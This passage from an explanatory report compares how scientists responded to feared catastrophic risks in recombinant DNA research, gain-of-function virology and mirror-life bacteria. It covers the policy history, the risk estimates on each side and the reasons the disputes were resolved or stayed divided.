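NIH's new advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended. On 23 June 1976, NIH issued full guidelines that matched each kind of experiment to a level of physical and biological containment. At an earlier public hearing on the draft, Curtiss pointed out that people might think scientists who did the experiments had a vested interest in the rules, and suggested consulting a wider group.

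Harvard University wanted to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) recounts how the city council's hearings attracted television crews and national attention. Singer and Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist, defended the research, while the biologists Jonathan King, George Wald and Ruth Hubbard opposed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes*. With distinguished scientists on both sides, council members couldn't simply defer to the experts. The council imposed its own moratorium, which it lifted in early 1977.

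By then members of Congress were also proposing laws to control the research, and many biologists who had been willing to limit their own work didn't want politicians to regulate it. In March 1977 a television interviewer asked Berg whether he regretted speaking out. According to Distillations, he said it had been right "in that time and place" but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to decide again.

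Some of the most prominent critics thought the guidelines addressed too narrow a danger. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose measurements of DNA had helped Watson and Francis Crick work out its structure, objected to irreversible interference with the results of millions of years of evolution. Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology and attended Asilomar, worried about moving genes across the natural barrier between bacteria and higher organisms. Both were senior scientists who understood DNA as well as almost anyone, so their concern didn't come from inexperience or ignorance. In *Dealing With Experts*, members of the activist group Science for the People doubted that molecular biologists or anyone else knew enough to guess at the broader ecological or evolutionary threats.

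### How the rules were relaxed

In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met molecular biologists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss whether foreign genes could turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. They concluded that the risk was not serious. K-12 had spent decades in laboratories and could no longer establish itself in a healthy gut, and one added gene would not give it the many abilities needed to cause an epidemic.

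Virologists held a similar meeting at Ascot, England, in January 1978. They concluded that copying a virus's DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less so. That December NIH relaxed its guidelines and suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. Congress never passed any of the bills. By about 1982 local institutions were responsible for the little oversight that remained.

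Several of the people who had raised the alarm changed their position along the way.

| Scientist | Early position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| James Watson | Signed the 1974 letter | Called for an end to the moratorium in February 1975 |
| Roy Curtiss | Stopped some of his own experiments in 1974 and wanted tighter restrictions | Considered experiments with K-12 harmless by June 1977 |
| Maxine Singer | Co-wrote the 1973 warning | Complained by early 1979 that the rules were not relaxing fast enough |
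| Paul Berg | Led the 1974 committee | Opposed any law on the research by January 1979 |

### The case that evidence changed their minds

Curtiss is the best example of a scientist who appears to have changed his mind because of evidence. He had been more cautious than most of his colleagues and had suspended his own work. He then developed a crippled strain of *E. coli* for recombinant DNA experiments, which gave him unusually direct knowledge of what the bacteria could survive. According to the catalogue entry for a letter he wrote in June 1977 (Curtiss, 1977), he had come to regard experiments with the K-12 strain as harmless and wanted NIH to ease its requirements for them.

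Discoveries about genes were reassuring too. In 1977 biologists found that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions, called introns, which cells must remove before making a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so a random piece of human or animal DNA was much less likely to make *E. coli* produce something harmful than people at Asilomar had feared.

Two teams also tested the danger directly, using polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at NIH reported in 1979 that *E. coli* carrying polyoma DNA did not infect mice. In a separate test on mouse cells, sponsored by the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), none of the recombinant molecules was as infectious as ordinary polyoma DNA, and most were much less infectious.

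These tests showed why K-12 couldn't spread, which was much stronger evidence of safety than the fact that it hadn't spread so far. By about 1978 scientists had carried out more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA and seen no sign of harm. That record makes a large risk of disaster per investigation unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one. If each investigation had a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting an epidemic, the chance of completing 250 without one would still be about 78%.

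Reassuring evidence came early enough to explain some of these events, but not all of them. Curtiss's work and the Falmouth meeting came before NIH relaxed its rules, so they could have contributed to that decision. The polyoma results were published after the first relaxation, so they are better evidence that it was safe than an explanation of why it happened. Watson changed his mind in 1975, before most of the reassuring evidence existed. He ran a laboratory that studied tumour viruses, and had complained in 1973 that the National Cancer Institute must either pay for safety measures or declare the viruses harmless. His change of mind may have had more to do with the cost of the restrictions than with the biology.

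### The case that scientists closed ranks

Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright, two of the best-known scholars of the controversy, argue that scientists were also defending their freedom to run their research without outside control. Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) describes how the organisers of Asilomar limited the discussion to technical hazards, leaving out eugenics, warfare and public control of research. This reduced the problem to biosafety, which molecular biologists were best placed to solve.

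In *Molecular Politics*, Wright, a historian of science, examines the later meetings and treats biomedical research as an industry that lobbied against regulation. In her account, controls weakened while scientific uncertainty persisted, so the evidence alone can't explain the change in policy. The experts at Falmouth had mainly considered whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, and their answer was less informative about harm to laboratory workers, gene transfer to hardier bacteria, or experiments with other organisms. Scientists and officials nevertheless cited it as a reason to stop worrying about recombinant DNA in general.

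The European records support Wright's interpretation. In February 1976 EMBO's advisers said rules should be no stricter than the forthcoming American guidelines, although they acknowledged that there was little evidence either way. They planned the polyoma tests partly to reduce regulation. By late 1977 European laboratories were doing virus experiments in moderate-security facilities while American rules still required the highest security, and EMBO's representative said so at a public NIH hearing. American scientists could then argue that caution was making them lose their lead. NIH and EMBO organised the Ascot meeting the following month without officially inviting Britain's regulatory advisory group, which included members of the public and representatives of laboratory staff.

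Scientists' statements also support the argument about autonomy. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later explanation that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Berg (1979) wrote to Senator Harrison Schmitt that he was "unalterably and unequivocally opposed" to any federal, state or local law on recombinant DNA research. By 1980–81, some of Asilomar's organisers were proposing to make the remaining rules voluntary.

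But a wish for autonomy can't by itself explain why concern faded, because it also helps to explain the strict rules of 1975. Scientists protected their independence at Asilomar by showing that they could restrain themselves, and two years later by arguing that Congress didn't need to restrain them. The second argument became much more convincing once specialists had ruled out the most frightening scenario. A test designed to reduce regulation could also have backfired by showing that polyoma was more infectious inside bacteria.

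Money probably mattered more as the decade went on. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and several laboratories raced to clone the insulin gene. In early 1977 a UCSF team used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, and kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the mistake. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". These scientists were also young, so youth had not made them cautious. But Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building an artificial insulin gene, and its scientists made insulin in bacteria in September 1978, before NIH relaxed any rules. The company therefore had less need for weaker rules than its rivals did.

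Drug companies had another reason to be calm. In an article filed with *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977), Abbott's research director, Ronald Wiegand, said he would rather work with recombinant DNA than with a known infectious agent. Abbott stood to profit from the technique, but the comparison was reasonable for someone whose staff already handled dangerous germs.

Evidence explains well why biologists stopped fearing an epidemic from K-12. Wright and Krimsky better explain why answering that narrow question did so much to settle the wider dispute. Chargaff's and Sinsheimer's objections, for example, didn't depend on K-12, and no experiment on mice could have answered them.

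Few people now think the feared epidemic was likely, but that doesn't make the original pause a mistake. Scientists in 1974 couldn't have known what they would learn by 1978, and they asked only for a delay while they found out. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH rules delayed research by two or three years at most. He thinks the main problem was that NIH had no clear procedure for revising the rules as evidence arrived. Walters served three terms on NIH's advisory committee, so he was partly judging his colleagues' work.

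### What worried recombinant DNA scientists later

After the controversy had died down, Isaac Rabino surveyed scientists who worked with recombinant DNA. He questioned 430 in the United States in 1988–89, another group in Europe in 1992, and 1,257 in the United States in 1995. *The Biotech Future* (American Scientist, 1998) summarises the results.

| Survey | Public attention mostly beneficial | Public attention mostly harmful |
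|---|---|---|
| United States, 1988–89 | Almost twice as many as said harmful | Almost a quarter |
| Europe, 1992 | A quarter | A third |
| United States, 1995 | More than half | Fewer than a fifth |

American scientists seem to have become more comfortable with public scrutiny, although Rabino surveyed a new sample each time. In 1995 fewer than a fifth of those surveyed thought federal regulation was endangering American competitiveness. In Germany, 92% of the scientists surveyed in 1992 feared that their country would lose its competitive edge because of controversy and regulation, compared with just over a third in Britain. Scientists in all three countries did similar research and remembered the same false alarm, so that memory can't explain why their views of regulation differed so much.

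Many of the Americans worried about commercialisation instead. In 1995, 96% approved of universities collaborating with industry, but 65% of those who approved had serious reservations about commercialisation. More than half of all respondents thought it encouraged secrecy, and half thought it shifted attention too far from science towards financial gain.

Rabino's summary shows what bothered the scientists once the rules had become routine, but it includes no figures on how dangerous they thought their experiments were. It doesn't show whether evidence or self-interest had made them less afraid. The sample would also have left out anyone alarmed enough to give up recombinant DNA research, as Mertz had done.

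## How did scientists divide over gain-of-function research and mirror life?

Biologists largely ended their argument about recombinant DNA within about five years. Virologists and epidemiologists have been arguing since 2011 about experiments that can make viruses more dangerous. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror life, warned against creating these organisms, which would be made of mirror-image molecules.

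In both cases the experts agreed on most of the biology and had no confirmed example of the disaster they feared. Their different reactions may help show what besides evidence makes scientists take a catastrophic risk seriously.

### What counts as gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a property that it lacked. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found such research around the world, involving many methods and pathogens. Much of it is routine, and the dispute is about a small part of it. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) quotes the US government's 2017 definition of a "potential pandemic pathogen", which is one likely to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause significant illness or death. Such a pathogen counts as "enhanced" if researchers have made it more transmissible or virulent.

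Both sides dislike the term "gain-of-function research." The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby, two leading critics of the experiments, think it can mislead because it also covers harmless work. More than 150 virologists complained in *Virology under the Microscope*, a 2023 commentary, that people had come to treat it as a synonym for engineering pandemics.

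### From a pause to rival petitions

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. Roughly 60% of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the virus rarely passed from person to person. The teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so in nature, and which genetic changes to watch for. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, a US advisory board asked the teams to hold back publication because the details might help someone make a weapon.

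In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They extended it into 2013, then resumed work under stricter safety rules. Many other scientists were not satisfied, and in December 2013 more than 50 researchers asked the European Commission to have the risks and benefits formally evaluated, as Scientific American's *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research* reported.

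Accidents at American government laboratories revived the argument in 2014. Staff had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and forgotten samples of smallpox had turned up. On 14 July, the Cambridge Working Group (2014), made up of 18 scientists, lawyers and policy specialists, called for limits on experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. They suggested starting with a modern version of the Asilomar process. Several of the group had served on the advisory board that reviewed the 2011 papers. According to the blog Avian Flu Diary (2014), their statement appeared the day after NIH released 11 of the board's members.

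A group called Scientists for Science replied within two weeks that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely and that this work was necessary for medicine. The group pointed out that recombinant DNA research had no rules in 1975, whereas pathogen research already had many. It thought the best protection was to run laboratories well, rather than to limit the types of experiment.

In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. About 18 NIH projects may have fallen under the pause, which did not apply to vaccine development or monitoring natural viruses. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a framework requiring a special review before funding work on enhanced pathogens.

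### Who signed which statement

Fouchier and Kawaoka signed the Scientists for Science statement, and Kawaoka helped write it, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*. CIDRAP is a research centre at the University of Minnesota whose director, Michael Osterholm, signed the rival statement. The virologist Paul Duprex, one of the group's three founders, said they had to choose between staying quiet and explaining their research, while other people were "scare-mongering".

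The Cambridge group's first 18 signatories included four people at schools of public health, a professor of public law and the head of a vaccine charity. But some signatories were laboratory scientists, including the virologist Michael Imperiale and the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall.

Hundreds more scientists soon signed one statement or the other. Edelmann, Moody and Light (2017), in *Disparate foundations of scientists’ policy positions on contentious biomedical research*, matched 378 signatories with 19,257 of their publications. They used the papers to identify each person's specialities and earlier collaborators, then tested how well these predicted which statement the person signed.

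Scientists who worked mainly on virology, immunology or cellular biochemistry tended to sign for Scientists for Science, which defended gain-of-function research. Those who worked on public health, evolutionary genetics, HIV vaccines or the social side of health care tended to sign for the Cambridge group, which criticised it. Speciality was the better predictor for defenders, and their collaborators' choices added little. Collaborators' choices were the better predictor for critics, whose field hardly mattered once the team took collaborators into account.

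Edelmann and colleagues suggest that virologists and immunologists drew on their knowledge of laboratory safety, while critics of gain-of-function research came from many fields and joined through colleagues. This explanation is plausible, but virologists would also have tended to sign in support of the research if they feared that restrictions would spread to their own work. The team notes that the vast majority of signatories had no direct stake in gain-of-function research. This rules out a simple financial motive for most of them, but they could still have signed out of loyalty to their field.

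The stronger influence of colleagues also doesn't mean that the critics had thought less about the problem. A virologist would have heard about the dispute at work, whereas an expert on health care might have heard of it only if a friend asked for a signature. All the collaborations began before the dispute, so people hadn't chosen collaborators for their side in it, but they may always have preferred to work with people who shared their outlook. The study also leaves out everyone who signed neither statement.

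A few scientists don't fit the division. Ian Lipkin, an infectious disease researcher at Columbia University, signed the 2013 letter asking for a formal review and, seven months later, the statement by Scientists for Science.

### How likely is an accident?

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) made the best-known estimate of the danger of gain-of-function research, in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They used records of four accidental infections in American high-security laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Models of flu outbreaks suggested a 5–60% chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does this research.

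They also estimated that such a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, assuming it infected 24–38% of the world and killed 1–60% of those infected. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because 1% of 24% of 7 billion people is about 17 million. Their estimate of the average toll, at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year, is consistent with 17 million rather than 2 million.

Fouchier replied in January 2015 with an estimate for his own laboratory.

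| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected | 0.2% per laboratory-year | Less than 0.00001% per worker-year |
| The infection spreads | 5–60% | Less than 0.00025–0.003% |
| Result | A pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years | An infection that spreads less than once in 33 billion years, with ten workers |

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, noted that none of the four recorded infections involved a virus. He then lowered his estimate of the risk for each of his laboratory's precautions. He assumed that sealed cabinets and trained staff made an infection at least ten times less likely, that vaccination cut the remaining risk by 65%, and that antiviral drugs cut what was left by 80%. If someone did become infected, he expected the same vaccine and drugs to reduce the amount of virus they shed by a factor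 of 100, and quarantine to reduce spread by another factor of 100. He halved the result because the virus was less able to spread. He concluded that the risk was negligible.

Lipsitch and Inglesby argued in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015) that the factors of ten for the laboratory and 100 for quarantine were arbitrary because no data supported them. Without those factors, Fouchier's 33 billion years would become 33 million. They also used a standard statistical rule to show that if nothing has happened in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by 2,044, or 0.15% a year, which is close to their own figure of 0.2%.

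A deeper problem is that Fouchier's safeguards could all fail together. Suppose quarantine cuts spread a hundredfold when somebody notices an infection, but one infection in ten goes unnoticed. Quarantine would then cut average spread only about ninefold, because the unnoticed infections would cause nearly all the remaining cases. Emergency drugs would be useless against those same unnoticed infections. In all three accidents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recently disclosed, staff had sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory, believing it was safe.

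Fouchier was right, though, that an average for all high-security laboratories may exaggerate the danger at an unusually careful one. Lipsitch and Inglesby had already said so, listed several other reasons their figures might be too high, and presented the calculation as an illustration. Fouchier disclosed that he received public funding for this research and held a patent on a related technique. That is a reason to check his assumptions carefully, but they are weak regardless of who made them.

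NIH then paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, for an independent assessment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports Gryphon's estimate that American research of this kind had a 0.002–0.1% chance each year of accidentally causing a pandemic. If ten American laboratories were doing the work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's method would give 0.1–1%, so Gryphon's estimate was lower than the critics' but far higher than Fouchier's. The assessment didn't end the argument either. Ritterson and Casagrande, who helped write it, had doubts about the available data, and in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017) they called for basic research on how accidents happen.

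### Are the experiments worth it?

Scientists for Science argued that the benefits of research are often unexpected and build up slowly, so nobody can weigh them accurately in advance. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this is true of all research, including safer flu studies and work on better vaccines, so an experiment should be compared with other uses of the same money rather than with doing nothing. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, added an ethical version of the argument, based on the Nuremberg Code for medical research. They argued that an experiment that endangers human life must offer benefits that outweigh the risk and that no safer method could provide.

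Defenders named a specific benefit of the research. CDC experts said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding that viruses there had mutations the ferret experiments had identified as warning signs. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that this had improved anyone's decisions, because scientists had never identified a pandemic strain before it caused a pandemic. The flu virus that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning mutations, so watching for that mutation could have drawn attention to the wrong viruses.

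Compromise was also difficult because the two sides' estimates of risk and benefit were linked. In 2011 Fouchier described the altered virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". By 2015 he was arguing that it had adapted to ferrets and would probably spread less well among people. But if results in ferrets are a poor guide to people, they are also a poor guide to which natural viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave the example that if only a quarter of altered strains were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall by three-quarters, but three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false.

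Fouchier replied, in partial answer, that ferrets can still reveal general principles of how viruses travel through the air, as mice do for immunology. He also pointed out that natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, and argued that the experiments could save many lives if they made the next one even slightly less deadly. That argument assumes the experiments would help, and scientists disagreed about whether they would.

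### What surveys add

Petitions attract people with strong opinions, so surveys are a useful check. *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, by Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, surveyed virologists, epidemiologists and other experts. On average, virologists put the chance that a laboratory accident will cause the next pandemic at 8%, compared with 21% among epidemiologists, Medical Brief reported. The petitions showed a gap in the same direction. Yet 8% is a substantial risk, and the virologists' average estimate, which covered every kind of laboratory accident, was far above Fouchier's estimate for his own work.

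Biosafety officers, whose job is to prevent accidents, were unimpressed by the 2017 framework. In spring 2024, Gillum and colleagues surveyed 541 biosafety and biosecurity professionals, about half of those they contacted. Respondents rated how well the policy reduced risk at an average of 2.65 on a scale from 1 (not effective at all) to 5 (extremely effective). The rating doesn't show which side they were on, because they could have found the policy too weak or thought it added paperwork without making anyone safer.

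Most life scientists rarely think about such risks. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) asked 127 researchers at one American university how often they considered accidents, deliberate misuse or the release of dangerous information, and how often a typical colleague should. Across the three risks, eight of 19 faculty members met their own standard, compared with nine of 65 students, postdocs and other staff. Faculty were also more likely to say that managing these risks was an official part of their job. Few participants worked with dangerous organisms, so the results are weak evidence about virologists, but they show that scientists can sincerely accept responsibility for a risk yet rarely think about it.

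### Why the dispute hardened

The two sides remained divided after COVID-19, and each found support for its position in the pandemic. Lipsitch said in Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) that, whatever the source of the virus, a global pandemic was no longer "a storybook or science fiction concern", and that experiments on highly dangerous strains were justifiable only in narrow circumstances. Defenders of the research could say that the pandemic proved how badly the world needed virologists.

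Suspicion that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan also turned a disagreement between specialists into a political one. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that some critics believed leading American science officials had secretly intervened in the debate about the virus's origin. Virologists felt under attack. The head of the American Society for Microbiology conceded that laboratories should report more to Congress, but called existing oversight otherwise sufficient and signalled concern that Congress might step in, according to *Virologists push back on more regulation of viruses made more lethal* by U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns for tighter control of the research. A similar concern had united recombinant DNA scientists in 1977.

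The Biden administration issued a stricter policy on gain-of-function research in May 2024, and that September a Senate committee approved a bill to move funding decisions from NIH to an independent panel. On 5 May 2025, a day before the Biden policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. The order also suspended such funding in the United States until officials wrote a new policy, which was due within 120 days. The deadline passed without one, and in the meantime NIH had to judge which existing grants the order covered.

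Politics can't be the main explanation, however, because the two sides had already formed in 2014. The kind of evidence available explains the split better. Biologists in the 1970s could test their fears about recombinant DNA on mice. Nobody can ethically test whether an altered flu virus spreads among people, and a laboratory could go decades without an accident whether its yearly risk was one in 10,000 or one in a billion. No experiment was likely to prove either side wrong soon.

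By 2014, laboratories, grants and staff also depended on the research. A virologist who accepted the critics' estimate would have had to accept the end of colleagues' projects. The Cambridge group was asking people to stop work because of a calculation by epidemiologists, many of whom had never worked in a high-security laboratory. Scientists for Science said its members were united in defending "the reputation of science in general, and microbiology in particular", which made a technical disagreement sound like an attack on a profession.

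Not everyone took a fixed position. In 2023 Casadevall and Imperiale, who had both signed the Cambridge statement, helped run a workshop for scientists with differing views. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern (GOFROC)* (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023) reports that the workshop produced five findings, including that research on infectious agents is necessary and that the disputed experiments are a very small fraction of biology. Lipsitch and Inglesby had already agreed with their opponents on both points in 2014. The two sides could still talk to each other, but they had moved very little on the main question.

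### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from the right-handed form and its proteins from the left-handed one. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. It could not evolve from existing life, but scientists might one day build one.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. Viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have trouble attacking it. Because some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, it could find food outside the laboratory. The authors couldn't rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal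 species, including humans, and they doubted that drugs or other countermeasures could stop the spread.

The 38 authors included specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, and two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter. Some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and the first author, Kate Adamala, gave up her work towards a mirror cell. Most of the group were sceptical at first that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk, but became "deeply concerned" as they examined the question. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, describes the 300-page technical report that the group released with the article.

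These changes of mind are impressive, but they don't show how persuasive scientists in general found the evidence, because anyone who had examined it and remained sceptical would have had no reason to sign.

The authors invited other scientists to prove them wrong. They recommended that governments not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders not pay for it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. But they proposed no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs, or on most research into synthetic cells.

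Scientists met to discuss the warning in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. They broadly supported never creating a mirror organism, and a May 2026 proposal that AI researchers stop work together cited that support as a model. They found it harder to agree on which earlier steps to restrict. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that fear of a remote danger shouldn't hold back useful research on mirror molecules. Zhu mainly disagreed about where to stop, whereas Fouchier and Lipsitch disagreed about whether there was a serious danger at all.

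### Why the reactions were so different

Four explanations seem plausible, and the two cases differ on nearly all of them.

| | Gain-of-function research in 2014 | Mirror life in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Careers at stake | Established laboratories; about 18 NIH projects possibly affected | A few early projects |
| Benefits | Defenders said they had already arrived | At least a decade away, and mostly available by other means |
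| Who raised the alarm | Mostly people who didn't do the experiments | A group that included people working towards the goal |
| The feared mechanism | An infected worker starts an epidemic | A bacterium evades immune systems and predators |

Mirror life was easier to give up because it didn't exist yet. Adamala and colleagues thought it was at least a decade away, and estimates in *The story of mirror life* (2025) range from 10 to 50 years. Few researchers would lose a job or a grant if nobody ever made it. Zhu's objection also fits this explanation, since Zhu's own work was close to the proposed limits. But scientists sometimes hold back even when they depend on the work. Flu researchers paused their own experiments in 2012, as recombinant DNA scientists had in 1974. Both groups expected to start again, though, while Adamala and colleagues were asking for a permanent ban.

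It is hard to separate the effect of mirror life's distant benefits from the effect of how few scientists had careers in it, because a technology with no near-term use employs few people. But the distant benefits did let the scientists who warned about mirror life avoid the argument that had divided virologists. They could say that other methods would make the same drugs, and nobody could point to a patient or a public health agency that already relied on mirror bacteria.

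Thomas Inglesby and David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, raised the alarm in both disputes. They were among the Cambridge group's first signatories in 2014 and co-wrote the mirror life warning ten years later. The scientists who had created the altered viruses opposed them in 2014, but their co-authors in 2024 included scientists who had hoped to create mirror life, so opponents couldn't easily dismiss the warning as the work of outsiders who didn't understand the research. However, those scientists may have been willing to join them because they had little to lose by giving up mirror life.

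Having a precise mechanism seems to matter least. Critics of gain-of-function research described a simpler danger than critics of mirror life did, and parts of it had already happened. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* recounts that laboratory accidents caused a smallpox outbreak in Britain in the late 1970s and SARS outbreaks in Asia in 2003 and 2004. Virologists understood what the critics feared but thought it very unlikely. With mirror life, scientists could partly check the mechanism without creating the danger. Experiments had already shown that mirror proteins often fail to provoke a normal immune response, and researchers can do more such tests without making anything alive.

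Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. Recombinant DNA, a third case, helps a little, because insiders raised the alarm even though they had careers at stake and expected benefits soon. They agreed to a pause but not a lasting ban, which suggests that warnings from insiders can start a period of restraint but that something else has to sustain it.

Mirror life could provide another test if people come to have more to lose by giving it up. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make mirror-image drugs much easier to produce but would also bring a mirror organism closer. Scientists at the Manchester meeting were already debating whether to restrict mirror ribosomes. If companies start to sell such drugs, the people asked to stop will have employees, investors and patients to consider, unlike most of the people who gave up pursuing mirror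 bacteria in 2024.
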